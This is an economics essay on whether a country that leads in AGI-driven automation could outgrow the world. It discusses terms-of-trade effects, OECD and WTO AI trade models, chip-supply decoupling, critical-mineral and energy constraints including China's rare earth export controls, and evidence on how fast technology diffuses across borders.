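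The "long run" could also be too long to matter here. Suppose the leader always spends a tenth of its consumption budget and a tenth of its investment budget on imports. If σ is 2 and output rises a hundredfold, imports become ten times as expensive relative to home goods. This raises the cost of living, and of new machines, by only about a quarter (10^0.1 = 1.26), so people in the leading country are still about 79 times better off. If the economy had been growing at 30% a year with 5% depreciation, it would slow to about 23%. Growth would fall to 3% only if imports became more than two million times as expensive.

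That calculation would be far too optimistic if the leader couldn't do without some of its imports, which seems most likely for minerals and fuel. As the prices of those imports rose, they would take up a larger share of the leader's costs, and growth would slow much sooner.

The leader could also keep its export prices up by selling new products instead of more of the old ones. If the number of its products rises by a factor of N, its relative income rises by a factor of N^(1/σ) × G^(1 − 1/σ). With σ at 2 and a hundredfold rise in output, ten times as many products would take the leader to 92% of world income instead of 78%. If new products multiplied as fast as output, its export prices wouldn't fall at all. This argument is strong if machines can do research, but it may not be decisive, because growth rates still converge in a version of Acemoglu and Ventura's model where countries choose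 which goods to make and how many.

A second escape is for the leader to make goods it used to import. With a hundred times its old capacity, it wouldn't put all of it into the goods it already exports. It could make its own cars, clothes and machine tools, and might start exporting those as well. Its output would then be a closer substitute for everyone else's, which moves it towards the top of the table. Other countries' export prices would fall too, so those countries would gain less from the leader's abundance.

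### What the OECD and WTO models find

How far the leader's prices fall depends largely on what it sells. *AI Meets Trade*, a study for the OECD by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), uses three levels for the elasticity of substitution. The elasticity is above one between different countries' versions of the same product, such as Turkish and Italian food, and exactly one between the broad categories that consumers buy. It is only 0.05 to 0.2 between inputs from different industries, because a carmaker can't easily use plastic in place of steel.

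Suppose the United States were the leader and sold German factories only AI services. Extra advice on building robots would soon be worth little without more machinery to build them, so the low elasticities would apply. If American robots made cars, those cars would compete with German ones, and an elasticity above one would apply. AGI that did only cognitive work could therefore produce an enormous quantity of services but earn surprisingly little from selling them abroad, whereas full automation would let the leader shift into goods whose prices held up better.

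The OECD study estimates how much AI will raise real income per person over the next decade. Its model covers 76 countries and 45 industries, connected by the trade flows of 2019. For each industry in each country, Filippucci and colleagues multiply three numbers: the average productivity gain on tasks where AI helps, which they put at 30%, the share of tasks where it helps, and the expected rise in the share of firms using AI. They then let prices and trade adjust and let workers move between industries. In the central scenario, firms adopt AI about as quickly as they adopted computers and the internet.

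In that scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per person in OECD countries. The United States and Switzerland are near the top, and Mexico and Colombia near the bottom. Differences of this size would hardly change shares of world output. If annual growth rose by 0.95 points in the United States and by only 0.1 everywhere else, the US share would rise from 26% to just under 28% in ten years.

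Some of these gains reach other countries through cheaper goods and services. If AI makes Turkish carmakers more productive, German drivers pay less for Turkish cars. They also benefit if Turkish carmakers use Chinese steel that AI has made cheaper. Lower import prices account for up to half of the total gain in Central and Eastern European members of the OECD, and sometimes more in Latin American ones.

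But countries that only wait for cheaper imports gain very little. Filippucci and colleagues modelled what would happen to each country if it alone didn't adopt AI. The median OECD country gained about 0.03 percentage points of growth a year, or 0.3% over the decade. It paid less for its imports but lost customers at home and abroad to more productive competitors, and the two effects almost cancelled out. The loss of competitiveness was particularly large for countries that specialise in services where AI helps most, such as finance in Britain and information technology in Israel. It was also large for exporters of easily replaced commodities, such as Norway and Australia.

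This result is worse for followers than the simple formula implies. In the formula, each country has its own product, and the leader's growth makes everyone else's products more valuable. In the OECD model, countries sell competing versions of the same products, so growth abroad can also lower a follower's export prices. But the experiment is harsher than the case of a single leader, because the country that doesn't adopt competes with countries that all have. If only the leader had automated, most of a follower's competitors would be other followers.

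The World Trade Organization (WTO)'s *World Trade Report 2025* compares four scenarios for the period to 2040, which differ in how far poorer countries catch up. In all of them, AI lowers the cost of trading, takes over some tasks from workers and makes those tasks more productive. By 2040, world output is 12–13% higher in these scenarios than it would be without AI, and world trade is 34–37% higher.

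In one scenario, poorer countries don't catch up in digital infrastructure, and AI raises output by 14% in high-income countries, 11% in middle-income countries and 8% in low-income countries. In a second, countries with weaker infrastructure close half of the gap, and low-income countries gain 11%. In a third, they also partly match the leading region's productivity in the tasks that AI takes over, and the order reverses, with gains of 15% in low-income countries, 14% in middle-income countries and 12% in high-income countries. The fourth scenario has the same infrastructure improvement as the second, but countries also get better at producing AI services. This adds almost nothing to output, because countries can import those services as long as they are able to use them. Countries behind the leader would therefore benefit more from a broadband network and firms that know how to use AI than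 from a national AI industry.

Neither study models full automation. The WTO assumes that AI takes over about 3% of low-skilled workers' tasks and 7–9% of other workers', and that AI services make up about 2% of world output by 2040. Filippucci and colleagues leave out robots and assume that at most 80% of firms will ever adopt AI. These assumptions produce modest growth. *Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the WTO's scenarios, puts the gain in the most favourable case at 13.2% of world output over 15 years, or about 0.8% a year. Both models help explain how trade spreads the gains from AI, but they can't show whether trade would let other countries keep up with an economy in which machines build more machines.

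### The cost of leaving trade

A leader with more than half of world output could try to pull away by trading less. In Davidson's argument, this would stop the followers from sharing in the leader's growth, and in Acemoglu and Ventura's model, a country that doesn't trade can grow at its own rate indefinitely. But no country today makes everything it needs, and AI depends on traded goods, from raw materials to finished chips. The WTO estimates that this trade was worth $2.3 trillion in 2023.

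Chipmaking is Davidson's main example. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that Taiwan's TSMC uses to print the finest circuits onto chips. If the United States cut itself off from trade, it would keep the chips it already had, but Davidson suggests it might have to rediscover everything ASML has learned before it could make more. The rest of the world would also suffer, since it would lose American chip designs and equipment.

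The damage could be so large because the elasticities of substitution between industrial inputs are low. If an input accounts for 5% of a country's costs and its supply falls by 84%, output would fall by about 9% with an elasticity of one. With an elasticity of 0.2, the top of the OECD study's range, it would fall by two thirds. Part of the evidence for that range comes from the aftermath of Japan's 2011 earthquake, when firms had little time to find other suppliers. Given several years, firms could redesign products and build new factories, so a gradual break would reduce output less than a sudden one.

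In Davidson's example of sudden decoupling, output in every country falls to a third of its previous level. A leader with 60% of world output would still have 60%, and would still be on course to outgrow the others. Davidson argues that the loss might be brief, because an economy that doubles every year, or even every week, soon recovers. Recovery would take about four years at a steady 30% a year, and about 19 months if output doubled every year. It would take longer under his own equation, because the growth rate would also fall to a third of its previous level. An economy that had been growing at 30% a year would need more than seven years.

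The leader keeps its share only if its output falls by no larger a proportion than the rest of the world's. If the leader's output fell to a third and the rest of the world's fell by half, a 60% share would drop to 50%. A stall would be just as dangerous. If the leader stood still for three years while it rebuilt its chip industry, and the rest of the world kept growing at 30% a year, its share would fall from 60% to 41%. It would lose its majority after about 18 months, or after seven if the others' output doubled every year. Fast growth shortens the leader's recovery, as Davidson says, but it also means the leader loses more of its share with each month of delay. Which effect is stronger depends on whether AI speeds up the building of chip factories as much as everything else.

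Davidson considers gradual decoupling more plausible. The leader would keep importing while it built replacements at home, so its output would grow more slowly but never fall. If the effort cut its annual growth from 30% to 25% for four years, its economy would end up about 15% smaller than otherwise. A leader that began with 60% of world output would still have 56% if everyone else kept growing at 30%. That loss seems bearable, but four years might not be enough to reproduce what ASML and TSMC took decades to learn, even with 25% growth.

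Davidson argues that if other countries believed the leader could do without trade, it could negotiate terms that let it keep trading and still pull ahead. How much it could demand would depend on who would lose more if trade stopped. A leader still years from making its own advanced chips would be in a weak position, and its suppliers would have good reason to press their own demands before its new factories were ready.

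## Could the owners of minerals and energy hold the leader back?

Even a leader with enough engineers and time to build its own version of ASML's machines couldn't create a copper deposit. An economy that builds many more machines needs much more material. A robot's motors need copper wire and usually magnets containing rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Some of its chips may need gallium or germanium. Robots also need electricity, which means more power plants, transformers and cables, and often more fuel. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an organisation of energy-importing countries, estimated in 2026 that planned copper supply would fall about 25% short of demand in 2035, even without explosive growth.

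These materials are cheap now. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources' share of income is still below 5% and isn't rising appreciably. According to the IEA, rare earths make up less than 1% of a car's value, and tripling their price would add about 0.1% to the car's price. But an input's share of costs can be small because the input is plentiful, and that share can rise if the input becomes scarce.

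Energy's cost share can change greatly. *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth* (Stern and Kander, 2011) counts food, fodder and firewood as energy along with coal and oil. By this measure, Sweden's energy cost about 90% of GDP in 1800 and just above 10% in 2000. The 1800 figure is so high partly because GDP omits some of the food and firewood that households produced for themselves. In the paper's simulation, income per person in 2000 would have been only 42% of its actual level if energy use had stayed at its 1800 level. If fuel quality and the efficiency of fuel use had also stayed the same, income per person would have fallen to a third of its 1800 level as the population grew.

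### A hundred times the machines, the same resources

Suppose resources earn 5% of income, and output is

Y = 1 / (0.95/M + 0.05/R)

R is the quantity of resources and M is the quantity of all other inputs, mostly machines. Both start at 1. The elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5.

If M rises to 100 and R stays at 1, output rises to 1/(0.0095 + 0.05), or about 17 times its starting level. In a competitive market, the resource owners would then receive 0.05/0.0595, or 84%, of income. Adding more machines while R stays at 1 can never raise output above 20 times its starting level, because the 0.05 remains in the denominator.

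The resource owners' income therefore rises about 280-fold, while everyone else's rises less than threefold. The machine owners' total income peaks at about five times its starting level, when there are 19 times as many machines as at the start, and then falls because adding machines raises the price of resources. A leader that imported all its resources would suffer a version of Bhagwati's immiserizing growth, unless its government limited how much its companies bought.

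The result depends heavily on the elasticity. The table shows what happens when other inputs rise a hundredfold and resources don't increase.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output, compared with the start | Highest possible output | Resource owners' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.06 times | 1.06 times | nearly 100% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 times | 2.1 times | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 17 times | 20 times | 84% |
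| 0.65 | 44 times | about 260 times | 39% |
| 1 | 79 times | no limit | 5% |

Trammell and Korinek focus on the last case. They show that if resources are fixed and always earn 5% of income, a fully automated economy eventually grows 20 times as fast as its technology improves. Technology that improved by 1.5% a year would produce growth of 30%, compared with about 2% in an economy where capital earns a third of income. But growth would stay at 30% unless technology improved faster and faster. Even mild scarcity therefore weakens the argument that larger economies would grow faster.

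### How easily can an economy use less energy?

In the short run, an economy can hardly replace energy with other inputs. A factory that lacks fuel for its furnaces can't make up for it by hiring more workers. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.02 between fossil fuel and other inputs, estimated from American data. *Unraveling the drivers of energy-saving technical change* (Känzig and Williamson) finds 0.026 in quarterly data, using sudden changes in energy prices to separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price. If energy accounts for 5% of income and the elasticity is 0.02, halving a country's energy supply would cut its output by 47%, compared with only 5% if the elasticity were 0.5.

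Over longer periods, people invent ways to use less energy. In the United States, fossil fuel use per worker rose in step with output per worker from 1949 to 1973, and Hassler and colleagues find almost no energy-saving technical progress in those years. After the oil price rose, such progress sped up and fuel use per worker fell. In a related paper, *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (2021), they conclude that consumption can keep growing even if energy prices rise forever, and that energy's share of income would stay modest. Using about 150 years of Swedish data, Stern and Kander estimate the elasticity at between 0.64 and 0.69, though they suspect this is somewhat too high.

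Metal prices also suggest that long-run scarcity has been manageable. Hassler and colleagues find that the inflation-adjusted prices of copper, lead and zinc have swung widely but have not trended upward over the long run, although the world's use of metals has grown enormously since the nineteenth century.

That record comes from economies that grew slowly. In Sweden, the effective supply of energy, which combines quantity, quality and efficiency of use, grew by at most 4.2% a year in any of the half-centuries that Stern and Kander examined. In an economy growing at 30% a year, the effective supply of resources would have to grow about seven times as fast to keep them from becoming scarcer. If mines raised production by 5% a year, efficiency would have to improve by 24% a year. The estimates cover only energy, and particular minerals might be easier or harder to replace.

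### What the United States and China import

If the United States were the leader, minerals would be its main weakness. *US mineral supply chains remain exposed to China chokehold* reports that in 2025 the country relied on imports for more than half of its consumption of 54 minerals, up from 46 in 2024. It imported all of its supply of 16 of them, including gallium, natural graphite, manganese and yttrium. The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) says China was a major source of 14 of the 33 critical minerals for which the United States depends most on imports. Industries that rely on minerals produced $4.09 trillion of value, more than an eighth of the American economy.

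China's position comes mostly from refining. Hürriyet Daily News' *Critical minerals concentrated in fewer countries, says report* cites IEA figures from 2025 that rank China as the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 75%. Later IEA figures show the top refining country's average share, excluding rare earths, rising from 70% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Mining is distributed differently. Latin America and the Caribbean, for example, mine about 40% of the world's copper but refine only about a fifth of the main energy minerals they mine.

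Controlling ore gives a country a more lasting advantage than controlling refining, because other countries can build refineries but can't move ore deposits. China's share of the world's copper smelting capacity rose from about 15% in 2005 to about half today. A leader with plenty of robots could also build refineries at home and buy ore from several countries.

China would have different weaknesses if it were the leader. It imports roughly 70% of its crude oil and 80% of its iron ore, and in recent years it has usually spent more on imported chips than on imported oil. The United States exports more energy than it imports. China could replace some oil with electricity from its own coal, nuclear and solar plants, but probably not quickly. *The Aggregate Green Elasticity of Substitution* (Sousa, 2025) estimates an elasticity of substitution of only 0.50 between polluting and clean energy in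 the United States, where fossil fuels accounted for over 99% of transport's energy spending in 2022. The elasticity could be higher in China, which has far more electric cars.

A country can depend on foreign materials that it doesn't import directly. Refiners of copper, lithium, cobalt, nickel and rare earths use sulphuric acid, which is made from sulphur. In 2026, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz during the Middle East conflict blocked a route that carries half of the world's seaborne sulphur trade. According to the IEA, China restricted its exports of the acid in May, and acid became some refiners' largest cost. A leader that owned its mines and refineries could therefore still run short of metal if its refineries couldn't get enough acid.

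### What suppliers have gained by holding back

In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven heavy rare earths. Some carmakers outside China had to slow or temporarily stop production, according to the IEA. In October China announced wider controls, which would also have covered foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. It then agreed to suspend the October measures for a year in exchange for the United States cutting some tariffs and pausing an expansion of its own export restrictions.

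On 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension of its new rare earth controls by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licensing system is still in force, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports. China has also paused a 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, but has kept its ban on sales for military use, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Short extensions let China renew the threat of new controls every few months without imposing them.

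Estimates of how much damage China could do differ enormously. The IEA calculates that the full October controls could put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (2025), a USGS study, simulated year-long interruptions in American imports of 84 mineral commodities. The largest expected loss from any single interruption was about $4.5 billion, roughly 0.015% of American GDP.

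The IEA's figure is the value of all production outside China that depends on rare earths. The USGS estimated how much American GDP would fall after other producers had used their spare capacity and buyers had adjusted, and weighted each interruption by its probability. The USGS approach is closer to the actual cost of an interruption today, but it would understate the cost to a leader whose own growth had already used up the world's spare capacity. Even in today's economy, prices in the USGS model rose so far for four rare earths from China that the agency had to cap them.

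The 1973 oil embargo shows how this kind of power fades. That October, Arab oil producers cut output and stopped selling to the United States and some other supporters of Israel. The price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. The embargo ended the following March without the United States abandoning Israel, but oil stayed expensive for about a decade. Importers used less oil, companies developed fields in Alaska and the North Sea, and the price collapsed in 1986.

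During a dispute over a fishing boat in 2010, Japanese importers said China had stopped shipping them rare earths for about two months, which the Chinese government denied. China had also cut its export quotas that year. Prices of some rare earths rose more than tenfold, then lost most of that gain by 2013. Japan financed Lynas, an Australian company that refines rare earths in Malaysia, and China's share of world mining fell from over 95% to about two thirds. But once prices fell, new mines elsewhere struggled to make money, and the main American producer went bankrupt in 2015. As a result, China still controlled enough refining in 2025 to disrupt foreign car factories.

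### How long could suppliers keep up the pressure?

Stockpiles would give a leader time at modest cost. The IEA estimates that countries outside the dominant supplier could stockpile 11 high-risk materials for less than $900 million a year. In 2026 the United States announced Project Vault, a stockpile of rare earths, lithium, nickel and similar metals. But a fast-growing economy would use up its stockpiles sooner. A stock equal to five years of current use would last about three years and two months if use grew by 30% a year, and about two years and two months if it doubled every year.

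Recycling also meets less of a fast-growing economy's demand for metals. If machines last ten years and the use of a metal grows by 3% a year, the machines scrapped this year contain about 74% of the amount the economy now needs. If use grows by 30% a year, they contain only 7%. The IEA expects recycling to supply nearly 20% of the main energy minerals by 2040, up from around 10% today, but a leader growing explosively couldn't count on a share close to that.

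New refineries look more promising. For magnet rare earths, the IEA estimates that building supply chains outside China would cost about $60 billion over a decade, around a fifth of American private investment in AI in 2025 alone. New plants would cost 20% to over 150% more to build than those in the dominant producer country, and about 50% more to run. Buyers could afford this because the materials are such a small part of the cost of final products. Skills and equipment are harder to get. Only one company outside China supplies the equipment for one important process in making rare-earth magnets, and it reportedly charges more than ten times the Chinese price.

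AI could help the leader find substitutes faster. Hassler and colleagues assume a fixed number of researchers, so more research on saving energy means less progress elsewhere. Känzig and Williamson find such a trade-off in American data, where higher energy prices encouraged energy-saving inventions but reduced output and crowded out other kinds of innovation. A country with millions of virtual researchers could do both kinds of research at once. Fast growth would also help new designs spread. At 30% growth, at least half of all machines would be less than three years old, so a motor that needed no rare earths could soon be in most of them.

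New mines would probably take longer. AI can search geological data and operate digging equipment, but a mine also needs permits, roads, water and power, and often takes over a decade to develop. Some minerals are also by-products of others. Refiners get much of their germanium from zinc ore, for example, so they can't produce much more of it without processing more zinc ore.

These delays could matter a great deal even though the leader would eventually overcome them. In the earlier example with a hundred times as many machines, having ten times the resources, or using them ten times as efficiently, would raise output from 17 to 69 times its starting level and cut the resource owners' share from 84% to 34%. If the leader needed ten years to achieve this, a follower would have that long to copy its technology.

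Physical limits are much further away. Trammell and Korinek point out that rare earths occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so anyone with enough energy can extract them. Sunlight also brings more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as humanity uses. A single country has less room to grow. The United States covers about 2% of that surface and uses about a sixth of the world's energy, so even if it captured all the sunlight falling on its territory, its energy use could rise only about 600-fold. At 30% growth a year, that would take about 24 years, almost as long as the country would need to reach 99% of world output if the rest of the world grew at 3%. Nuclear power, better efficiency or resources in space would raise the limit.

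### Could suppliers act together?

Producers of the same mineral have to cooperate to keep its price up, but each gains by secretly selling more. Oil exporters kept prices up this way for about a decade after 1973. Cooperation can make a large difference where there are few producers. In the USGS study, losing Russian palladium for a year raises the price by 24% but cuts the available quantity by only about 5%, mainly because South Africa has spare capacity. A joint cut-off by the two countries would be much worse, according to the study, although it doesn't simulate one.

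A country that dominates the supply of one mineral can restrict it without partners. The Democratic Republic of the Congo restricted its cobalt exports in 2025, and the IEA reports that the price rose by around 130%. At that price, a supplier that sold half as much would earn 15% more. Restricting sales can therefore pay even if it wins no political concessions.

A leader might face several such suppliers, each able to stop production of some important machine. But like the members of an alliance of followers, each would be tempted to supply the leader in return for its AI. Many suppliers also have security or trade ties to the likely leaders. Australia, for instance, is an American ally but sells most of its iron ore to China.

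Scarcity could even widen the leader's advantage over countries that have no resources to sell. In a paper for Sweden's central bank, Gars and Olovsson argue that demand from technologically advanced countries can make fossil fuel too expensive for less advanced ones, which then rely on an energy source that doesn't improve. They show that this could have produced the Great Divergence. After AGI, an automated economy could similarly outbid poorer countries for copper and fuel. Copper exporters such as Chile and the Congo would gain, but a country that imported both its AI and its raw materials would fall further behind.

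### When the leader owns the mines

The leader could also collect some of the scarcity income itself by buying mines abroad. If it owned all the machines and half the resources in the earlier example, a hundredfold increase in machines would raise its income about tenfold, compared with less than threefold if it owned no resources. Its share of world income would then be larger than its share of world output.

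But the host governments could take much of that income. If they taxed 60% of what the leader's mines earned, its income would rise less than sixfold. Governments have more reason to do this when prices are high, and in the 1970s many oil-producing countries took over foreign-owned oilfields. Ownership doesn't guarantee supplies either. Chinese companies own many of the Congo's largest cobalt mines but still needed the Congolese government's permission to export the cobalt.

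## How fast do techniques cross borders?

Any number of countries can use the same method of refining copper, but they can't all mine the same deposit. If other countries could adopt the leader's techniques within months, the leader would have little time to widen the gap, however much metal and energy it had. It would have far longer if adopting each technique required years of training, new factories or the owner's permission.

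### Why ideas differ from machines

In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) classified goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use of it stops others from using it, and excludable if its owner can prevent others from using it. A robot is both, but its design is nonrival because a thousand factories can use it at once. Patents, secrecy or encryption may still make the design partly excludable. Firms pay for research because they can keep some of the benefit, and the rest goes to other people.

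Romer imagines a company that spends 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive and then makes 100,000 drives a year in one factory. A second factory doubles output with no further design work. If the company also doubles its design hours and gets a 30-megabyte drive, it produces three times as much storage from twice the inputs. A follower that obtains the design pays only for the factory and the workers.

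Skills are different because they belong to particular people. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. Much industrial know-how is of this kind, including tacit knowledge, which engineers learn by practice and can't fully write down. It spreads only as fast as people move or train one another. (An AI model's skills are an exception, since anyone who has the file can copy them.)

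### A North that invents and a South that copies

Krugman (1979), in *A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income*, divided the world into a North that invents new products and a South that learns to make them after a delay. Northern workers earn more because only they can make the newest products. If the stock of products grows at a rate i, and the South each year learns to make a fraction m of the products that only the North could make, the North's wage relative to the South's settles at

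((i/m) × (S/N))^(1/σ)

where S and N are the two workforces and σ is the elasticity of substitution between products.

Suppose the South has four times as many workers as the North, σ is 2, and i and m are both 5%. Northern wages are then twice Southern wages, and the North earns a third of world income. If invention becomes ten times faster but copying doesn't speed up, Northern wages rise to 6.3 times Southern wages and the North's share of world income rises to 61%. If copying also becomes ten times faster, the wage ratio and the North's share stay at their original levels.

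According to *Technology and Trade* (Grossman and Helpman, 1994), a survey of this research, the North gains from somewhat faster copying if copying is slow to begin with. It loses some of its wage advantage but gains more from being able to buy older products more cheaply.

Grossman and Helpman also examine what happens if research experience never crosses the border. In one example, two countries have equal workforces and wages, and each country's research gets cheaper as it invents more products. If the leader has invented 200 products and the follower 100, a new invention costs the follower twice as much, so all the research goes to the leader. When the leader has invented 400, the follower still has 100, and its costs are four times as high. The follower would have kept innovating without trade, but foreign competition pushes its workers into other industries.

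This lead is permanent, but it may not make the leader richer. As long as both countries also make ordinary goods that need no research, competition keeps their wages equal, and people in both can buy the same products and invest in the same companies. The leader gets richer only if the world spends enough on high-technology goods. The follower can overcome the lead if it has more skilled workers or a much larger workforce. If research experience crosses borders freely, an early lead has no lasting effect on which country does the research.

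Copying often costs less than inventing. In *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth*, Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1995) build a theory of catch-up on this difference. In their model, followers grow faster than the leader while techniques are cheap to copy, then slow down as copying gets more expensive. In the long run, discoveries in the leading economies set the growth rate for everyone. In *The Global Financial Resource Curse*, Benigno, Fornaro and Wolf (2025) use a model of this type in which slower American innovation eventually slows growth in developing countries too. By the same logic, faster growth in the leader would eventually speed up growth in its followers, though they would remain behind.

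### What happens when the leader speeds up

A simple equation shows how large that distance might be. It is a stripped-down version of one of the two catch-up equations that Benhabib and Spiegel compared:

Follower's growth rate = c × (R − 1)

R is the leader's technology divided by the follower's, and c is the speed of copying. This version leaves out the follower's own inventions, so when R is 1, the follower has nothing to copy and doesn't grow. When R is larger, the follower has more to copy and grows faster.

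If the leader grows at a steady rate g, the ratio settles at R = 1 + g/c, where both countries grow equally fast. It settles there because the follower grows faster than the leader when the gap is wider than this and more slowly when it is narrower. The table shows the result for two speeds of copying.

| Leader's growth | Ratio if c is 5% | Years behind if c is 5% | Ratio if c is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
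| 2% | 1.4 | 17 | 1.04 |
| 10% | 3 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 7 | 7 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 21 | 4 | 3 |

With c at 5%, a leader that accelerates from 2% to 30% annual growth eventually raises the ratio of its technology to the follower's from 1.4 to 7. The follower speeds up too. After five years it is growing at 14% a year and the ratio is 3.8, and after ten years it is growing at 25% and the ratio is 6. The follower's lag shrinks from 17 years to about seven, but the leader now grows far more in each of those years.

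If two economies were otherwise the same size, a ratio of 7 would give the leader 88% of their combined output, and a ratio of 21 would give it 95%. So even a leader whose output doubled every year would not quite outgrow a follower that copied at this speed. But if the leader's growth rate kept rising, the ratio would keep rising too, unless copying also sped up.

### How much do countries learn from each other?

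In *International R&D Spillovers* (1995), David Coe and Elhanan Helpman tested whether a country's productivity rose with its trading partners' past research. For each of 22 mostly rich countries between 1971 and 1990, they added up the other countries' research, weighting each partner by its share of the country's imports. They estimated that about a quarter of the benefits of research in the seven largest economies went to those economies' trading partners.

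In 1998, Wolfgang Keller replaced the real import shares with random ones and found that the estimated spillovers were about as large. Foreign research might still matter, but the original result couldn't show that its benefits arrived through imports. Research and productivity had also both been rising in most rich countries, and shared trends like this can make unrelated things look connected. In 2009, Coe, Helpman and Alexander Hoffmaister used statistical methods suited to such trends and still found spillovers. Countries with better universities and easier conditions for business gained more from them.

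Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum instead used patents to trace the spread of ideas. Inventors pay to patent an idea abroad only if they expect someone there to use it, so foreign patents give some indication of where ideas go. In a 1999 study, they fitted a model to patents, research and productivity in the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and France. They concluded that foreign research was about two thirds as useful to a country as its own, and that the United States and Japan together drove at least two thirds of growth in each of the five.

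These studies suggest that a permanent lead based on research experience is unlikely among rich countries, because such a lead would require knowledge to stay at home. Grossman and Helpman cite evidence that even in chipmaking, where practice matters a great deal, firms learn as much from foreign producers as from other domestic producers. They also cite patent research showing that knowledge spreads less readily over longer distances, at least for a time. They think knowledge reaches everyone but takes longer to cross borders.

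### Arrival and heavy use

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries and measured separately when each technology arrived in a country and how heavily the country went on to use it.

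A curve for each technology in each country shows its use over time, after adjusting for the country's income. The curves tend to have the same shape. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and a lower curve means the country uses it less, even long after it arrived. The method gave usable estimates for 65% of the country-technology pairs, and failed mostly where the data didn't cover the early years.

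New technologies now reach countries much sooner after they are invented. The average lag was 130 years for mechanised spindles, 47 for electricity, 14 for mobile phones and six for the internet. Because these lags are counted from invention, rich countries have them too, but theirs have shrunk less. Comin and Mestieri's trend lines imply that a technology invented in 1820 typically reached non-Western countries about 42 years after it reached Western ones (which here include Japan). For a technology invented in 2000, the difference is only about two years. Comin (2016) says mobile phones and the internet reached rich and poor countries within very few years.

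Heavy use has not spread in the same way. On Comin and Mestieri's index, the average intensity of use outside the West is 47% of the Western level. The gap tends to be wider for newer technologies, with the trend line falling from about 55% for a technology from 1820 to 22% for one from 2000. But a technology's age explains only about a tenth of the variation between non-Western countries, and in the full sample the gap is wider for cars and harvesting machines than for personal computers, mobile phones or the internet.

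Comin and Mestieri used a growth model to estimate how much of the widening income gap these trends could explain. Average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000. In the model, differences in the spread of technology account for about three quarters of this increase. Late arrival mattered most in the nineteenth century, and lighter use mattered most in the twentieth.

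*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, seems to find the opposite. Countries' use of a typical technology converges by 4% a year, and does so three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. The results are compatible if each new technology opens a gap that narrows over time without closing. The paper also finds that countries rank in much the same order across technologies, so a country that was slow to adopt tractors was probably slow to adopt telephones.

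How far a leading country could outgrow the world depends heavily on whether the relevant delay is the time until a technique first reaches other countries or the time until they use it as widely. If the United States grew 30% a year and other countries grew 3% until they matched that rate, a two-year delay in automation would raise the American share of world output from 26% to 36%, and a 13-year delay would raise it to 88%. Personal computers reached Spain soon after they reached the United States, but Spain had only as many per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a gap of 13 years.

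The delay with AGI would probably be shorter than Spain's. A Spanish firm that was slow to buy computers lost some efficiency, whereas one that was slow to automate during explosive growth could lose nearly everything. Latham-Proença makes this point about all historical lags, which come from technologies with ordinary payoffs. Higher payoffs speed up adoption when firms are merely reluctant. They help much less when a country lacks electricity, skills or foreign currency, or when machine makers can't meet demand and sell first to the countries where machines replace the most expensive workers.

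### What copying takes

In earlier work, Comin and Hobijn found four main influences on how quickly countries adopt technologies: education, type of government, openness to trade, and whether a country had already adopted the preceding technology. The last could make a late start hard to overcome, since a country without reliable electricity can't move straight to robots.

In the early 1960s the American company Cummins formed partnerships with Komatsu in Japan and Kirloskar in India to make its diesel engines, and both had access to the same designs. Komatsu soon matched American quality, while Kirloskar struggled with much higher costs, largely because it had fewer skilled workers and suppliers. Companies design techniques for the workers they have, so a technique from a rich country may suit a poorer one badly even if the design is free. AI that could do the engineers' work would remove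 part of this obstacle, but the country adopting the technique would still need the suppliers, power and machines.

Trade helps techniques spread because people learn from the products and firms they deal with. Buera and Oberfield (2020) model new ideas as combinations of a producer's own thinking and insights from other producers, including foreign ones. In their preferred version, the gains from trade are more than twice as large as in a model where ideas don't spread. The Chicago Fed's *The Global Diffusion of Ideas and Its Impact on Productivity and Growth* (2016), a summary of this research, gives post-war South Korea and recent China as prominent examples of countries that grew as they opened to trade. If follower countries learn this way, a leader that stopped trading with them would slow their progress but also lose access to their goods.

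Even rich countries that trade freely don't reach the same level of technology. Sampson's *Technology Gaps, Trade, and Income* attributes between a quarter and a third of the variation in wages among OECD countries to differences in technology. Gaps of that size leave some countries permanently richer, but they are far smaller than the gap one country would need to outgrow the others.

### Who caught up after the war

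Japan's income per person rose from 18% of the American level in 1950 to 73% in 1979, according to historical estimates that Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993) reproduce. It grew about 7.2% a year, compared with 2.2% in the United States. South Korea rose from roughly a tenth of the American level in 1960 to well over half today, and China from around a twentieth in 1978 to about a third. All three invested heavily, educated their workers and sold manufactured goods abroad while learning from foreign firms.

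Most poor countries did not follow them. *Technological Diffusion, Conditional Convergence, and Economic Growth* finds strong evidence that techniques spread to poorer countries, but also that productivity gaps persist in the long run because of geography and institutions. Latham-Proença cites World Bank data showing that income per person in sub-Saharan Africa fell by 0.3% a year between 2016 and 2024, although the region had more foreign techniques to copy than anywhere else.

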